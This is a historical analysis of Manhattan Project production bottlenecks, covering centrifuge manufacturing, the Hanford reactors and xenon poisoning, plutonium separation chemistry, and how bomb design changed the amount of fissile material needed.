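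The missing steps can easily look simpler than they were. Even when techniques are forty years old, people may not see how to combine them in a centrifuge. Zippe and his colleagues needed at least four years to do so, though they were a small group of prisoners in a country recovering from war. Kemp himself told MIT News' *3 Questions* in 2014 that the tools for making centrifuges had been state of the art in the 1950s and that the technical barrier disappeared only in the 1970s and 1980s. This is consistent with his argument that one good machine was possible in 1942, but it makes it harder to believe that thousands would have followed quickly.

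Popp and colleagues go further and say that modern centrifuges depended on a materials programme that took many years. This objection is weaker than it looks, because today's machines have to be cheap enough for their operators to sell reactor fuel at a profit, while a wartime plant only had to run for a year or two at almost any cost.

### From one machine to thousands

Even with a good design, the Army would have faced a very large manufacturing job. Westinghouse had offered to make 1,000 centrifuges a month, starting six months after it got an order. At that rate, 6,000 machines would be ready a year after the order, but 30,000 would take three years. More factories could have shortened this, but they would have competed with everything else the war needed. The machine that eventually worked was also small, and smaller centrifuges separate less, so switching to it might have increased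 the number required.

The machines then had to keep running, and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, had trouble keeping even a few hundred tanks going. If each of 25,000 centrifuges lasted a year on average, about 70 would fail every day, and the operators would have to replace them without upsetting the rest of the cascade.

American experts still regarded this work as unfinished in 1960. In a study that year, quoted by Burr, Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge plants, reported no sign that anyone had successfully run "even two interconnected centrifuges". Soviet work was secret, so the statement mostly reflects what Americans knew. Union Carbide expected an advanced industrial country to need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, even though Zippe's design already existed. A wartime project would have gone faster, but probably not fast enough to start from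 nothing in 1943 and finish by 1945.

The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because it didn't work well enough, and Kemp argues persuasively that the main thing missing was a better design. By January 1944, even a perfect machine would have come too late, because nobody had built the factories to make it in quantity.

The plan of May 1942 gives an idea of how much time an earlier breakthrough could have saved. At 100 grams a day from January 1944, a centrifuge plant would have needed until about July 1945 to make enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima bomb, so by itself it would have saved no time. By early March 1945, Oak Ridge had shipped 41% of the amount needed for a bomb, and a centrifuge plant running alongside Y-12 would have added about three-quarters. Together they would have reached the full amount in early February, about five months sooner than Oak Ridge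 did. That is well short of the year that the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford claims in Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, and the estimate assumes that the plant ran at full output from its first day. Westinghouse would also have needed a reliable design by the end of 1942, less than three years after the Navy began paying Beams to look for one.

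## From the Chicago reactor to Hanford

Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating isotopes, because chemists could extract it from a reactor's used fuel. But a reactor makes plutonium in proportion to its power, and Fermi's first reactor produced only half a watt when it started in Chicago in December 1942. Less than two years later, DuPont was running a reactor at Hanford that it had designed for 250 million watts.

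### Three reactors in 22 months

Running a reactor at one megawatt for a day takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions and uses up about a gram of uranium-235. For every ten fissions, about seven atoms of uranium-238 turn into plutonium, which gives about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, the figure Popp and colleagues use. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.3 kg of plutonium.

Ten days after the first chain reaction, Fermi raised the power of the Chicago reactor to 200 watts, which was still too little to need a cooling system. He had built it to show that a chain reaction was possible and to measure *k*, the number of new fissions each fission causes. Its uranium was in lumps inside the graphite. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (Hayes, 2017) points out that this would have made the fuel hard to remove.

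The next step was X-10, the Clinton reactor at Oak Ridge. DuPont designed it for one megawatt, and it later ran at about four. It had 1,248 horizontal channels through a block of graphite, and air flowing through them carried away the heat. Workers pushed new uranium slugs in at the front, and the used ones fell out at the back into water. X-10 was a pilot plant for making and extracting plutonium, and it also supplied samples to Los Alamos. The B reactor at Hanford was the first built to make plutonium in quantity.

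| Reactor | First chain reaction | Power | Cooling | Time to make 6.3 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | December 1942 | 200 watts | none | 115,000 years |
| X-10 | November 1943 | 1 megawatt | air | 23 years |
| B | September 1944 | 250 megawatts | water | 34 days |

X-10's design power was 5,000 times the Chicago reactor's 200 watts. The design power of Hanford's B reactor was 250 times that of X-10, or 1.25 million times the Chicago reactor's power.

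The reactors grew much less in size than in power. Fermi's Chicago reactor contained about 50 tons of uranium, mostly as oxide, and 400 tons of graphite. The first water-cooled design for Hanford required 200 tons of uranium and 1,200 tons of graphite. A chain reaction can run at almost any power, so the hard part was removing the heat, and the engineers had learned nothing about that from the Chicago reactor.

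### Decisions that could not wait for X-10

When Groves asked DuPont to take on the work in the autumn of 1942, the company thought, according to Gosling, that it might be possible to mass-produce plutonium by 1945 under the best circumstances, but that the chances were low. The Chicago laboratory had planned to build an intermediate reactor and then a helium-cooled one that would make 100 grams of plutonium a day from March 1944.

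DuPont also preferred helium at first. It ranked water fourth, behind heavy water and liquid bismuth, because water absorbs neutrons and corrodes uranium. Then Fermi found that *k* was higher than expected, so a reactor could lose some neutrons to water and still run. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with Chicago, chose water in late February 1943. He worried that it might boil in the tubes, but he worried more that the compressors for a helium reactor would not be ready in time and that the reactor's shell would leak.

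That same month DuPont broke ground for X-10. Greenewalt had wanted an air-cooled pilot plant because it would have much in common with a helium-cooled reactor, but Hanford would now use a different kind of cooling. The Nuclear Museum says there was no time to build another pilot plant. DuPont designed X-10, while the Chicago laboratory checked the design and was responsible for the physics and chemistry (Nuclear News, 2018).

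Groves approved the Hanford site on 16 January 1943, and by late March the plan was for three water-cooled reactors, called B, D and F. Builders started on B's water plant on 27 August. DuPont's designers released the reactor plans on 4 October, and construction of the reactor building began that month, before X-10 first sustained a chain reaction on 4 November.

If DuPont had waited for X-10 to run before choosing how to cool the Hanford reactors, it would have lost about eight months and learned little about water cooling, and B Reactor might not have started until May 1945. DuPont did learn from X-10 how to prepare the graphite blocks, and the reactor also gave operators practice and provided the first real fuel for testing plutonium extraction.

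X-10's plutonium samples probably saved more time than any of this. They began reaching Los Alamos in the spring of 1944, and tests on them showed that the plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. Hanford's first plutonium did not arrive until February 1945, so without X-10, Los Alamos might have spent most of another year designing a plutonium gun.

### Land and labour

The reactors needed a large supply of cold water, plenty of electricity and a site far from any town. Hanford had the Columbia River and a power line from the Grand Coulee Dam. The Army took 428,000 acres (173,000 hectares), most of it sagebrush, and made about 1,500 people leave. Many landowners thought the Army's offers were too low and went to court, where juries tended to agree with them. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge, settled many claims out of court to save time.

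Disputes over land prices did not delay construction, because a judge had given the Army possession of the land in February 1943. When the Manhattan Project ended in December 1946, 237 properties were still unsettled. The land cost $5.1 million, less than 2% of what the Army spent on Hanford.

Finding workers for Hanford was harder. Planners expected to need 25,000 to 28,000 builders, but the number peaked at 45,096 on 21 June 1944. The camp's barracks and huts could hold 39,000 people, and another 12,000 lived in trailers. Popp and colleagues report that DuPont interviewed more than 262,000 applicants and hired over 94,000 to keep an average of 22,500 at work, or about four hires for every job.

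Labourers earned about $8 a day, at least twice the usual wage, but the site was isolated and conditions were poor. Secrecy made matters worse, since workers who did not know what they were building often felt that their work did little for the war. Groves ordered that workers who quit be asked why.

Skilled workers were especially scarce. DuPont's welding test was strict because nobody would be able to reach many of the welds once the reactors had run, and it eliminated 80% of applicants. In August 1944 the Army released 198 pipefitters from military service, but the first arrived less than two weeks before the B Reactor was ready for fuel.

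DuPont dealt with the shortage by giving priority to B. It stopped work on the separation plants in the summer of 1943 and moved their builders to the reactor. It also left out the refrigeration equipment that the cooling water would need in summer, since B would run through its first months in winter. Davis (2014), in *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn*, puts B's construction time at 11 months. More skilled workers might have shortened that a little, but they would probably have helped D, F and the separation plants more.

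### The reactor that stopped by itself

Fermi put the first slug into B Reactor on 13 September 1944. Two days later, with 400 of its 2,004 tubes loaded and no water in them, the reactor sustained a chain reaction. With water flowing, it needed 834 loaded tubes, and loading them took until 18 September. The operators began the first run at significant power on 26 September, although the National Park Service's *Hanford* and Davis both give that date for the first chain reaction.

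The operators started shortly before 11 p.m. and raised the reactor's power to 9 megawatts, less than 4% of what DuPont had designed it for. After about an hour the power began to fall, and they compensated by pulling out the control rods, which absorb neutrons. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, one man on the shift recalls that eventually the rods could not come out any farther. By the evening of 27 September the chain reaction had stopped. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall remembered, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

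The next morning the reactor started up again, but it died down as before when the operators raised the power. They looked for a water leak and for neutron absorbers in the water, and found neither. A leak also would not have repaired itself overnight.

John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, explains in an interview for Web of Stories that the timing suggested fission was making one kind of atom that decayed into another, and that the second kind was absorbing the neutrons. He looked for a pair with the right lifetimes on a chart on his office wall and found iodine and xenon. Fermi and Greenewalt also worked out that xenon was the cause.

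Some fissions lead to iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in about 6.6 hours. A xenon-135 atom is more than 3,000 times as likely as a boron atom to absorb a slow neutron, and boron had been the worst impurity in the graphite. There is little xenon in the first hours of a run, but it builds up as the iodine decays, until *k* falls below 1 and the chain reaction stops. The reactor then makes no more iodine. Xenon-135 also decays, half of it in about nine hours. When enough has decayed, the reactor can start again.

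Tests in other reactors soon followed. One at X-10 found nothing, but Walter Zinn saw the same effect when he ran a small research reactor at Argonne, near Chicago, at full power for twelve hours. His result seems to contradict the claim, made in a letter in Physics Today, that nobody could have observed the poison at the lower powers of earlier reactors. The Argonne reactor had been running since May, and Wheeler had already warned that a fission product might absorb neutrons. A twelve-hour test could therefore have revealed the problem before Hanford started.

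### Five hundred spare tubes

More fuel would overcome the xenon by raising *k*. The physicists calculated that B could run at 14 megawatts with 1,000 tubes loaded, 94 megawatts with 1,600 and 216 megawatts with all 2,004. The reactor eventually reached its full 250 megawatts.

The Chicago laboratory's 1,500 tubes formed a rough circle, and DuPont had added 504 more in the corners of the square block. Some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious. Wheeler credits George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, with the addition. Graves's colleague Dale Babcock recalls, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, that he and Graves told DuPont's manufacturing director that the original design would probably fall short of 250 megawatts. The shield blocks, which had a hole for each tube, were almost ready to ship, but Babcock says the time lost in changing them was "acceptable".

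The Physics Today letter instead credits another DuPont man, Worthington, and says that adding a third to a plant's capacity was normal practice in chemical engineering. Both accounts fit the numbers, since 2,004 is a third more than 1,500. Neither suggests that DuPont foresaw the xenon problem. The company had allowed for an unknown problem, which made sense for a reactor 250 times as powerful as its pilot plant.

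To estimate the delay that xenon caused, B can be compared with the other two reactors.

| Reactor | Loading began | First run at power | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 September 1944 | 26 September 1944 | 4 February 1945 |
| D | 5 December 1944 | 17 December 1944 | 11 February 1945 |
| F | 15 February 1945 | 25 February 1945 | 8 March 1945 |

B took 131 days from its first run to reach full power. D took 56 days, and DuPont had filled all of D's tubes before starting it. At D's pace, B would have reached full power around 21 November, 75 days sooner than it did. Even if B had made no plutonium in those 75 days, the three reactors could have made up the loss in 25. In fact B ran at reduced power for much of that period, and the first reactor of its kind would have been slow to reach full power anyway. The shutdown probably set back the plutonium supply by one or two weeks. The effect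 on the first batch may have been smaller, since the first separation plant did not start work until 26 December.

Without the spare tubes, the delay would have been much longer. Based on the physicists' figures, a reactor with 1,500 tubes would probably have produced about 75 megawatts, or 30% of the power DuPont had planned. Adding tubes later would have required making new holes through the shield of a radioactive reactor.

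By mid-May 1945, about the latest that slugs could come out and still contribute to the July test, the three reactors had together done as much work as one reactor would in about 360 days at full power, assuming that each raised its power steadily during start-up. At 75 megawatts each, they would have needed until January 1946, about eight months longer, to do the same work.

The delay might have been shorter than eight months. DuPont could have removed slugs when they contained less plutonium and processed more uranium for each bomb, and it had built a third separation plant that it never used for production. The Physics Today letter argues that the reactor might not have worked at all, in which case the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. That seems too strong, because the physicists calculated that the reactor would still have run at reduced power, and the Hiroshima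 bomb did not use plutonium.

### Output and the wait for the first plutonium

With all three reactors at full power, Hanford's daily output was

3 × 250 megawatts × 0.75 grams = 562.5 grams,

or about 560 grams. At that rate, the 6.3 kg for one core took about eleven days. Popp and colleagues add that the reactors often ran above 250 megawatts to speed up production. With 1,500 tubes in each reactor, a core would have taken about 37 days.

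These figures apply only after the reactors and separation plants have been running steadily for some time. A new slug contains no plutonium and builds it up slowly, so the operators had to leave it in the reactor for weeks or months. If they took it out early, the separation plant had to dissolve more uranium to get the same amount of plutonium. But leaving the slug in too long made the plutonium less suitable for bombs, because some of it absorbed another neutron and turned into an isotope that gives off many stray neutrons.

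Hayes gives the irradiation time at B as about six weeks, while the Nuclear Museum gives an average of 100 days. The longer figure looks more accurate, because the operators replaced about a quarter of the tubes every four to six weeks, so a slug typically stayed in for at least 16 weeks. Six weeks may be the time between discharges. Slugs near the centre of the reactor absorbed more neutrons and were ready sooner than those near the edge.

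Because the slugs were irradiated for so long, the reactors always held a lot of plutonium. If each slug stayed in for 100 days and the operators replaced a few at a time, the average slug had been there for 50 days. At a combined 560 grams a day, the three reactors would have held about 28 kg, enough for more than four bombs. The operators had to build up this stock before they could remove plutonium as fast as the reactors made it.

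K-25's cascade also needed time to fill with uranium-235 before it could deliver highly enriched uranium. At both plants, capacity added late in the war contributed little to the first bombs. Hanford's F reactor reached full power on 8 March 1945, four months before the New Mexico test, so most of the plutonium it made by July came too late for that test.

B Reactor discharged its first irradiated slugs on 25 December 1944, according to Gosling, 90 days after its first run at power. The slugs were so radioactive that they had to stay under water for several weeks before DuPont could begin to extract the plutonium.

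## Separating plutonium: from micrograms to the canyons

A slug from a Hanford reactor was still almost entirely uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *T Plant, Chemical Separation Building*, only about one atom in 4,000 had turned into plutonium, so a tonne of slugs contained about 250 grams of it. The plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, usually given as 6.2 kg, had to come from about 25 tonnes. The reactor made about seven atoms of plutonium for every ten fissions, so each tonne also held some 350 grams of fission products, the fragments of split uranium atoms, which made the slugs dangerously radioactive. DuPont needed a chemical process to remove both the uranium and the fragments, and a factory that people could run and repair without going inside.

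Plutonium separation caused very little delay, although it had looked like one of the riskiest parts of the project because chemists had to design the process with only a few thousandths of a gram of plutonium.

### Chemistry in a drop

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them. Plutonium can also exist in different chemical states, depending on how many electrons its atoms have lost. By early 1942 Seaborg's group at Berkeley, working with traces detectable only by their radioactivity, had found two states that behaved differently. When certain solids formed in a solution, they carried down plutonium in the lower state, in which it has lost fewer electrons, but left plutonium in the higher state dissolved.

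*Forty Years of Plutonium Chemistry* (Seaborg, 1982) describes how the group turned this into a method. The chemists put the plutonium in its lower state and formed the solid, which took the plutonium and left behind the uranium and most of the fission products. They then dissolved the solid, changed the plutonium to its higher state and formed the solid again. This time the plutonium stayed in the liquid, and the solid removed impurities that had accompanied it in the first step. After several rounds, only an element that behaved almost exactly like plutonium in both states could remain with it.

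Seaborg moved to Chicago in April 1942 to develop a process for separating plutonium at the plant. He could not be sure that a solid that carried a trace of plutonium out of solution would also carry the much larger amount in the plant's solutions. To test this, his chemists needed solutions as concentrated as Hanford's would be, but that summer they did not have even a microgram of plutonium.

Physicists could make a few micrograms of plutonium by bombarding large amounts of uranium with neutrons from cyclotrons at Berkeley and St Louis. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Seaborg recalls handling such small amounts by working under a microscope with extremely small volumes. A microgram of plutonium in a drop of 15 cubic millimetres has the same concentration as 67 grams in a cubic metre.

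On 20 August 1942 Burris Cunningham and Louis Werner isolated about a microgram of plutonium as a pinkish speck, and much of the laboratory came to look at it. On 10 September they weighed 2.77 micrograms of plutonium oxide. *Seaborg's plutonium?* (2015) gives the plutonium content of that oxide as 2.44 micrograms and reports tests on an object from Berkeley's hazardous-materials store that is probably the same sample.

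Arthur Wahl at Berkeley needed 45 kg of uranium and two months of bombardment to get 200 micrograms of plutonium. The same weight of Hanford slugs would contain about 11 grams, more than 50,000 times as much. Until the autumn of 1943, cyclotrons were the only source of plutonium, and they produced about two milligrams in all.

### Bismuth phosphate and its rivals

The Chicago chemists also studied ways to extract plutonium with solvents, turn it into a vapour or make it stick to a surface. Seaborg and Charles Cooper, the DuPont engineer working with him, decided to keep several methods going but gave priority to the one the group knew best, which used a fluoride as the solid. By late 1942, according to Gosling, Cooper's staff were having trouble with this method.

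Stanley Thompson had joined Seaborg's group that October and was trying phosphates of various metals. On 19 December he tested bismuth phosphate, without much hope, and it carried down more than 85% of the plutonium. Cunningham and Werner repeated the test the same day with stronger plutonium solutions and got 98%.

Many chemists did not believe that bismuth phosphate could carry plutonium out of solution. A plutonium ion in the lower oxidation state has four positive charges and a bismuth ion has three, so there was no obvious reason for plutonium to replace bismuth in a solid. Gerber (1996), in *The Plutonium Production Story at the Hanford Site*, attributes the effect to the similar crystal structures of bismuth phosphate and plutonium phosphate. Doubts continued for months, and Seaborg's microchemists had to keep repeating the experiment at Hanford's concentrations.

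The exact yield of each step mattered because losses compound. A five-step process that recovers 85% of the plutonium at each step ends with 44% of it, while one that recovers 98% ends with 90%.

DuPont pressed for a decision in late May 1943, and Greenewalt chose bismuth phosphate. Even Seaborg had no strong preference between it and the fluoride method, but the fluoride was corrosive, a serious fault in a plant that nobody could enter. Gosling says Greenewalt also relied on Seaborg's guarantee that bismuth phosphate would recover at least half the plutonium. Recovering only half would have halved Hanford's output, so each core would have taken more than three weeks to produce instead of eleven days.

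DuPont still used the fluoride method in a later stage, when there was much less liquid to treat, because it needed less solid than the bismuth phosphate method to carry the same amount of plutonium. It also removed some fission products that bismuth phosphate missed.

Seaborg believed that nobody would have chosen bismuth phosphate without the microgram tests, and that choosing another process could well have delayed the plutonium. A delay is plausible for the solvent and vapour methods, which were much less developed, but less so for the fluoride method, with which Wahl had already recovered 92% of his plutonium in September 1942. The fluoride and bismuth phosphate processes could also use similar equipment, so DuPont could have gone back to fluoride without redesigning everything. Solvent extraction replaced bismuth phosphate at Hanford only in the 1950s.

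### From two micrograms to 250 grams

Gosling describes the scale-up from the laboratory to the plant as "on the order of a billion-fold". The table breaks it into steps.

| Plutonium | Amount | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First weighed sample, September 1942 | 2.44 micrograms | – |
| Wahl's sample, September 1942 | 200 micrograms | 82 times |
| All cyclotron plutonium by autumn 1943 | 2 milligrams | 10 times |
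| A day's output of X-10 at one megawatt | 0.75 grams | 375 times |
| One tonne of Hanford slugs | 250 grams | 333 times |
| The Nagasaki core | 6.2 kg | 25 times |

A tonne of slugs contained about 100 million times as much plutonium as the first weighed sample, and a whole core contained about 2.5 billion times as much. Gosling's factor of a billion corresponds to about 2.4 kg, the amount of plutonium in ten tonnes of slugs.

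The task was easier than these numbers make it sound, because a reaction in a drop usually goes much the same way in a tank if the concentrations are the same, and the microchemists had made sure that they were. K-25's designers could not rely on small samples of the barrier in the same way, because a good coin-sized sample did not show that a factory could make hectares of it.

Chemists working with a drop under a microscope could not learn how well a large tank would mix or how fast its equipment would corrode. Their cyclotron samples were also far less radioactive than reactor fuel. DuPont tested these conditions in a pilot separation plant beside X-10 at Oak Ridge. Builders finished the plant in November 1943, the month X-10 started, which gave the company 13 months to learn from it before the first run at Hanford. Without the pilot plant, DuPont would have gone from two milligrams to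 250 grams in one step, a 125,000-fold increase.

Experience with the pilot plant at Oak Ridge also led DuPont to cut the number of separation plants planned for Hanford from eight to four. In the summer of 1944 it settled on three, called T, B and U.

### A factory that nobody could enter

Each plant's main building was a canyon, a long, shielded structure whose operators worked outside its radioactive part. Workers nicknamed the canyons "Queen Marys", after the ocean liner. The National Park Service's *Hanford T Plant Virtual Tour* gives T Plant's length as 875 feet (267 metres), while Gosling gives 800 feet for the canyons in general. Both figures are about right because T Plant had an extra 65-foot section for testing equipment.

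Forty concrete cells along the bottom of the canyon, under heavy removable covers, held the tanks and the machines that separated solid from liquid. Three galleries, one above another, housed the electrical equipment, the pipes and the operators behind a concrete wall seven feet (2.1 metres) thick. Each round of chemistry left the plutonium less radioactive, and by the time it moved to the next building, its gamma radiation had fallen to a hundred-thousandth of the original level.

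DuPont's engineers had to assume that anything in a cell might break and that nobody could go in to fix it. They gave most of the cells the same layout and designed pipe connectors that came apart by loosening a single nut. A crane operator in a shielded cab could lift off a cell's cover, undo the connectors, take out the broken machine and lower in a new one. Operators watched their work through periscopes or on television. They preferred the periscopes because the television picture was poor, but radiation blackened the glass lenses, and DuPont had to replace them with plastic ones.

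Raymond Genereaux, who managed the separation plants for DuPont, had the operators install the equipment by remote control, as if the canyon were already radioactive. This let them find parts that did not fit or that a hook could not reach while someone could still walk in and fix the problem.

Crews started on T and U in June 1943, but DuPont needed the builders for B Reactor, and construction was only 3% complete by the end of the year. Stainless steel pipe and one of the cranes also arrived late. Most of the construction took place in 1944, and T was ready that December.

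### The wait for slugs to cool

Slugs spent a few hours to a day in a pool behind the reactor. A remotely controlled train then took them to another pool, five miles away, where they stayed for a few weeks or as long as 50 days, according to Gerber.

Cooling the slugs mainly meant letting them become less radioactive. Many fission products decay within days or weeks, after which the slugs were less dangerous to handle. Dissolving the slugs also released radioactive gases, and waiting reduced one of the worst, iodine-131. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 7% is left after 30 days and just over 1% after 50. The wait also gave the plutonium time to finish forming, because half of the neptunium in a slug takes more than two days to turn into plutonium.

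Cooling delayed all of Hanford's plutonium but did not reduce the amount the site could make in a month. At full output, a wait of 30 to 50 days kept 17 to 28 kg of plutonium in the pools, enough for roughly three or four cores. More reactors would have filled the pools faster without shortening the wait.

How long irradiated fuel cooled before processing was partly a choice. In the summer of 1945, managers shortened the cooling time to get plutonium to Los Alamos sooner. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Army, wanted fuel to cool for 90 to 125 days, largely to limit the radioactive iodine released over the surrounding area. Hanford's shorter cooling times during the war saved several weeks but released more iodine.

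### First runs and first shipments

T Plant began processing irradiated uranium on 26 December 1944. Gosling dates B Reactor's first discharge of slugs to 25 December, which leaves no time for cooling. DuPont probably removed some slugs earlier. If it did so in late November, they would have cooled for about a month.

The first batch was ready on 2 February 1945, after 38 days in the separation buildings. Colonel Matthias carried it by train from Portland to Los Angeles and handed it to a courier from Los Alamos. Including a month of cooling, the plutonium had taken about ten weeks to go from the reactor to the end of separation. Later batches must have moved faster, because by April Hanford was sending kilogram quantities every five days.

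The plutonium was at least 98% pure, and Los Alamos complained only about silica fibres from the filters. B Plant started on 13 April. U Plant was used for training and never processed irradiated uranium.

### Why separation held up so little

Cooling added weeks to the schedule, but the separation plants added very little. If T Plant had been ready in October 1944, it would have had no cooled slugs to process, because B Reactor had only just started. DuPont could therefore move builders from the canyons to the reactor in 1943 without delaying the first plutonium much, if at all. A faster process might have saved a few weeks on the first batch, though most of the plutonium for the bombs of summer 1945 came out of the reactors later.

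This margin would have been useless if the chemistry had failed. Thompson's discovery was partly luck, since he had no strong reason to expect bismuth phosphate to work. But the project did not depend on him as it had depended on Beams for the centrifuge, because it already had a fluoride process that worked in the laboratory, and other groups were trying different methods. Seaborg's guarantee of 50% recovery also meant that the process could lose a lot of plutonium and still be good enough to build.

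This safety required work that the project never used. Henry Smyth's official report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, acknowledges that a large share of the plutonium research done between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never serve its original purpose. Some of that research covered dangers that never appeared, and some covered rival processes. One of the three canyons was also surplus. The duplicated chemistry was a small effort compared with a possible delay to Hanford's entire output, because much of it needed only a few dozen chemists and a couple of milligrams of plutonium.

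## How bomb design changed the amount of material needed

The amount of fissile material a bomb needed depended on its design. In late 1941, before the Army took over the project, American estimates of the critical mass ranged from 2 to 100 kg.

### Sizing the plants before anyone knew the answer

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kg for pure uranium-235. The modern figure is 46 kg. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, explains that their figure was too low because Frisch and Peierls overestimated the chance of a fast neutron splitting a uranium-235 nucleus by a factor of about eight. The error did not harm the project, because their memorandum helped persuade the British government to set up the MAUD committee.

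Later estimates rose and fell. The table gives the figures for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 and the time a plant would take to make that much at 100 grams a day, the output first planned for Y-12.

| Estimate | Critical mass | Time at 100 grams a day |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg | 6 days |
| MAUD committee, 1941, most likely | 9 kg | 3 months |
| MAUD committee, 1941, pessimistic | 43 kg | 14 months |
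| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2–100 kg | 20 days to 33 months |
| Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer, February 1942 | 5 kg | 50 days |
| Los Alamos conference, April 1943 | 60 kg | 20 months |
| Hans Bethe, Los Alamos, 1943 | 83 kg | 27 months |
| Modern value | 46 kg | 15 months |

A bomb may need more or less than this amount. Material around the core can reflect neutrons back into it, which lowers the critical mass, but a good explosion takes more than the critical mass. The times therefore show only how much the uncertainty mattered to anyone planning a plant.

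*Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of Los Alamos's official history, explains that the project could not size the plants without a reliable estimate of the material needed. It had to start building them anyway. Stone & Webster broke ground for Y-12 two months before the April 1943 conference. Oppenheimer's warning that July, one of several revisions to that estimate, led Groves to double the plant. Chadwick describes the scientists' moods swinging between elation and depression as the required output changed.

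Measuring the critical mass directly required kilograms of enriched uranium, and the plants had not made enough for Los Alamos to experiment with large spheres until April 1945. Until then, the physicists had to calculate the critical mass from measurements on tiny samples. In 1943 they overestimated how easily uranium-235 splits and underestimated how many neutrons each fission releases, but luckily the two errors largely cancelled.

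They knew even less about plutonium. In July 1943 the first physics experiment at Los Alamos used a barely visible speck of it to show that each fission released slightly more neutrons than a fission of uranium-235. Groves had approved the Hanford site six months earlier, and the plant the Army was building there would have been useless if plutonium had released far fewer neutrons.

Design ideas could also create a need for new materials. Los Alamos hoped for a time to make a bomb from uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. It wanted large amounts of boron-10, an isotope that makes up about a fifth of natural boron, mainly for this bomb. In February 1944 it estimated that it would need boron-10 at about the same rate as separated uranium, and Standard Oil of Indiana took on building a plant. Measurements then showed that a hydride bomb would be inefficient, and Los Alamos gave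 the design low priority after the spring of 1944.

### The isotope that ended the plutonium gun

Los Alamos at first expected to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium. It worked mostly on the plutonium gun, which had to fire faster because of plutonium's stray neutrons. Many of these neutrons came from light impurities, which release neutrons when the plutonium's radiation hits them. Chemists therefore tried to reduce some impurities to less than one part in a million.

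Some heavy nuclei split by themselves, a process called spontaneous fission. Plutonium made in cyclotrons did this too rarely to cause trouble. But research for the hydride bomb led physicists to expect that reactor-made plutonium would also contain plutonium-240, which builds up as a uranium slug spends more time in the reactor.

*The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021) reports that the first sample from the X-10 reactor went to Los Alamos in April 1944. Emilio Segrè's group found that it contained plutonium-240, a new isotope with a high rate of spontaneous fission. Hanford's plutonium would give off so many neutrons that no practical gun could bring the pieces together in time. Hanford's first reactor did not start until September, although *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) attributes the problem to plutonium supplied by Hanford.

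According to Gosling, two of the guns arrived in March 1944 and passed their field tests. To keep using them, the project would have had to remove the plutonium-240. According to the official history, this would have taken another large separation plant and could hardly have been done in time. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 differ in mass by about 0.4%, compared with 1.3% for the two uranium isotopes, so separation methods based on mass would have worked even less well than they did at Oak Ridge.

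Los Alamos had treated implosion as a backup. In the autumn of 1943 its theorists realised that a powerful enough implosion would compress the metal, and on 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to push the work harder. By the following spring, tests had shown that the metal collapsed very unevenly. The official history calls implosion "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one".

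The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) cites the minutes of a board meeting on 20 July, although the official history gives the date as August, when the reorganisation was under way. Oppenheimer moved implosion out of the Ordnance Division and split the work between two new divisions, one to study how implosions behave and the other to develop the explosives.

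Chemists had almost reached the plutonium purity needed for the gun when the change to implosion made it unnecessary, because a faster assembly can tolerate more stray neutrons. The gun research was still useful, since the uranium bomb needed a slower gun of the same kind. In December 1943, Segrè had found that uranium gave off fewer stray neutrons once cosmic rays were excluded, so its gun could be shorter, lighter and easier to build.

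With implosion, the project could still use Hanford's plutonium and did not need to build another separation plant. But Los Alamos did not yet know how to make implosion work, and had to spend most of the next year on it.

### How much each bomb used

The table compares the two bombs dropped on Japan, using Wellerstein's figures for the material and the usual published yields. The share of the material that split is calculated from these figures and the energy a kilogram of uranium-235 or plutonium would release if every nucleus split, which is about as much as 17,500 tons of TNT.

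| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | 64 kg of uranium, about 80% uranium-235 | 6.2 kg of plutonium |
| Yield, in tons of TNT | about 15,000 | about 21,000 |
| Amount that split | 0.9 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Share that split | 1.3% | 19% |
| Yield per kilogram | 230 tons | 3,400 tons |

The gun design used in the Hiroshima bomb was simple and reliable, but nearly 99% of the bomb's uranium did not contribute to the explosion. By the end of 1946, Oak Ridge had shipped about 1,100 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for only 17 such bombs.

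Part of the difference is due to plutonium's much lower critical mass rather than to design. Modern values for bare spheres are 10 kg for plutonium and 46 kg for uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kg of uranium-235. Scaling that by the ratio of the critical masses gives about 11 kg, still nearly twice the amount of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Implosion also got more energy out of the smaller amount.

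This advantage was far from obvious in April 1945, when Groves warned Stimson in a memorandum that implosion bombs would need more material and give less explosive effect per pound. He expected an implosion bomb to yield the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, compared with 8,000 to 20,000 tons for the gun bomb, which he called the "more certain, more powerful" type. An implosion bomb with 6.2 kg of plutonium would have split less than 5% of it to yield 5,000 tons.

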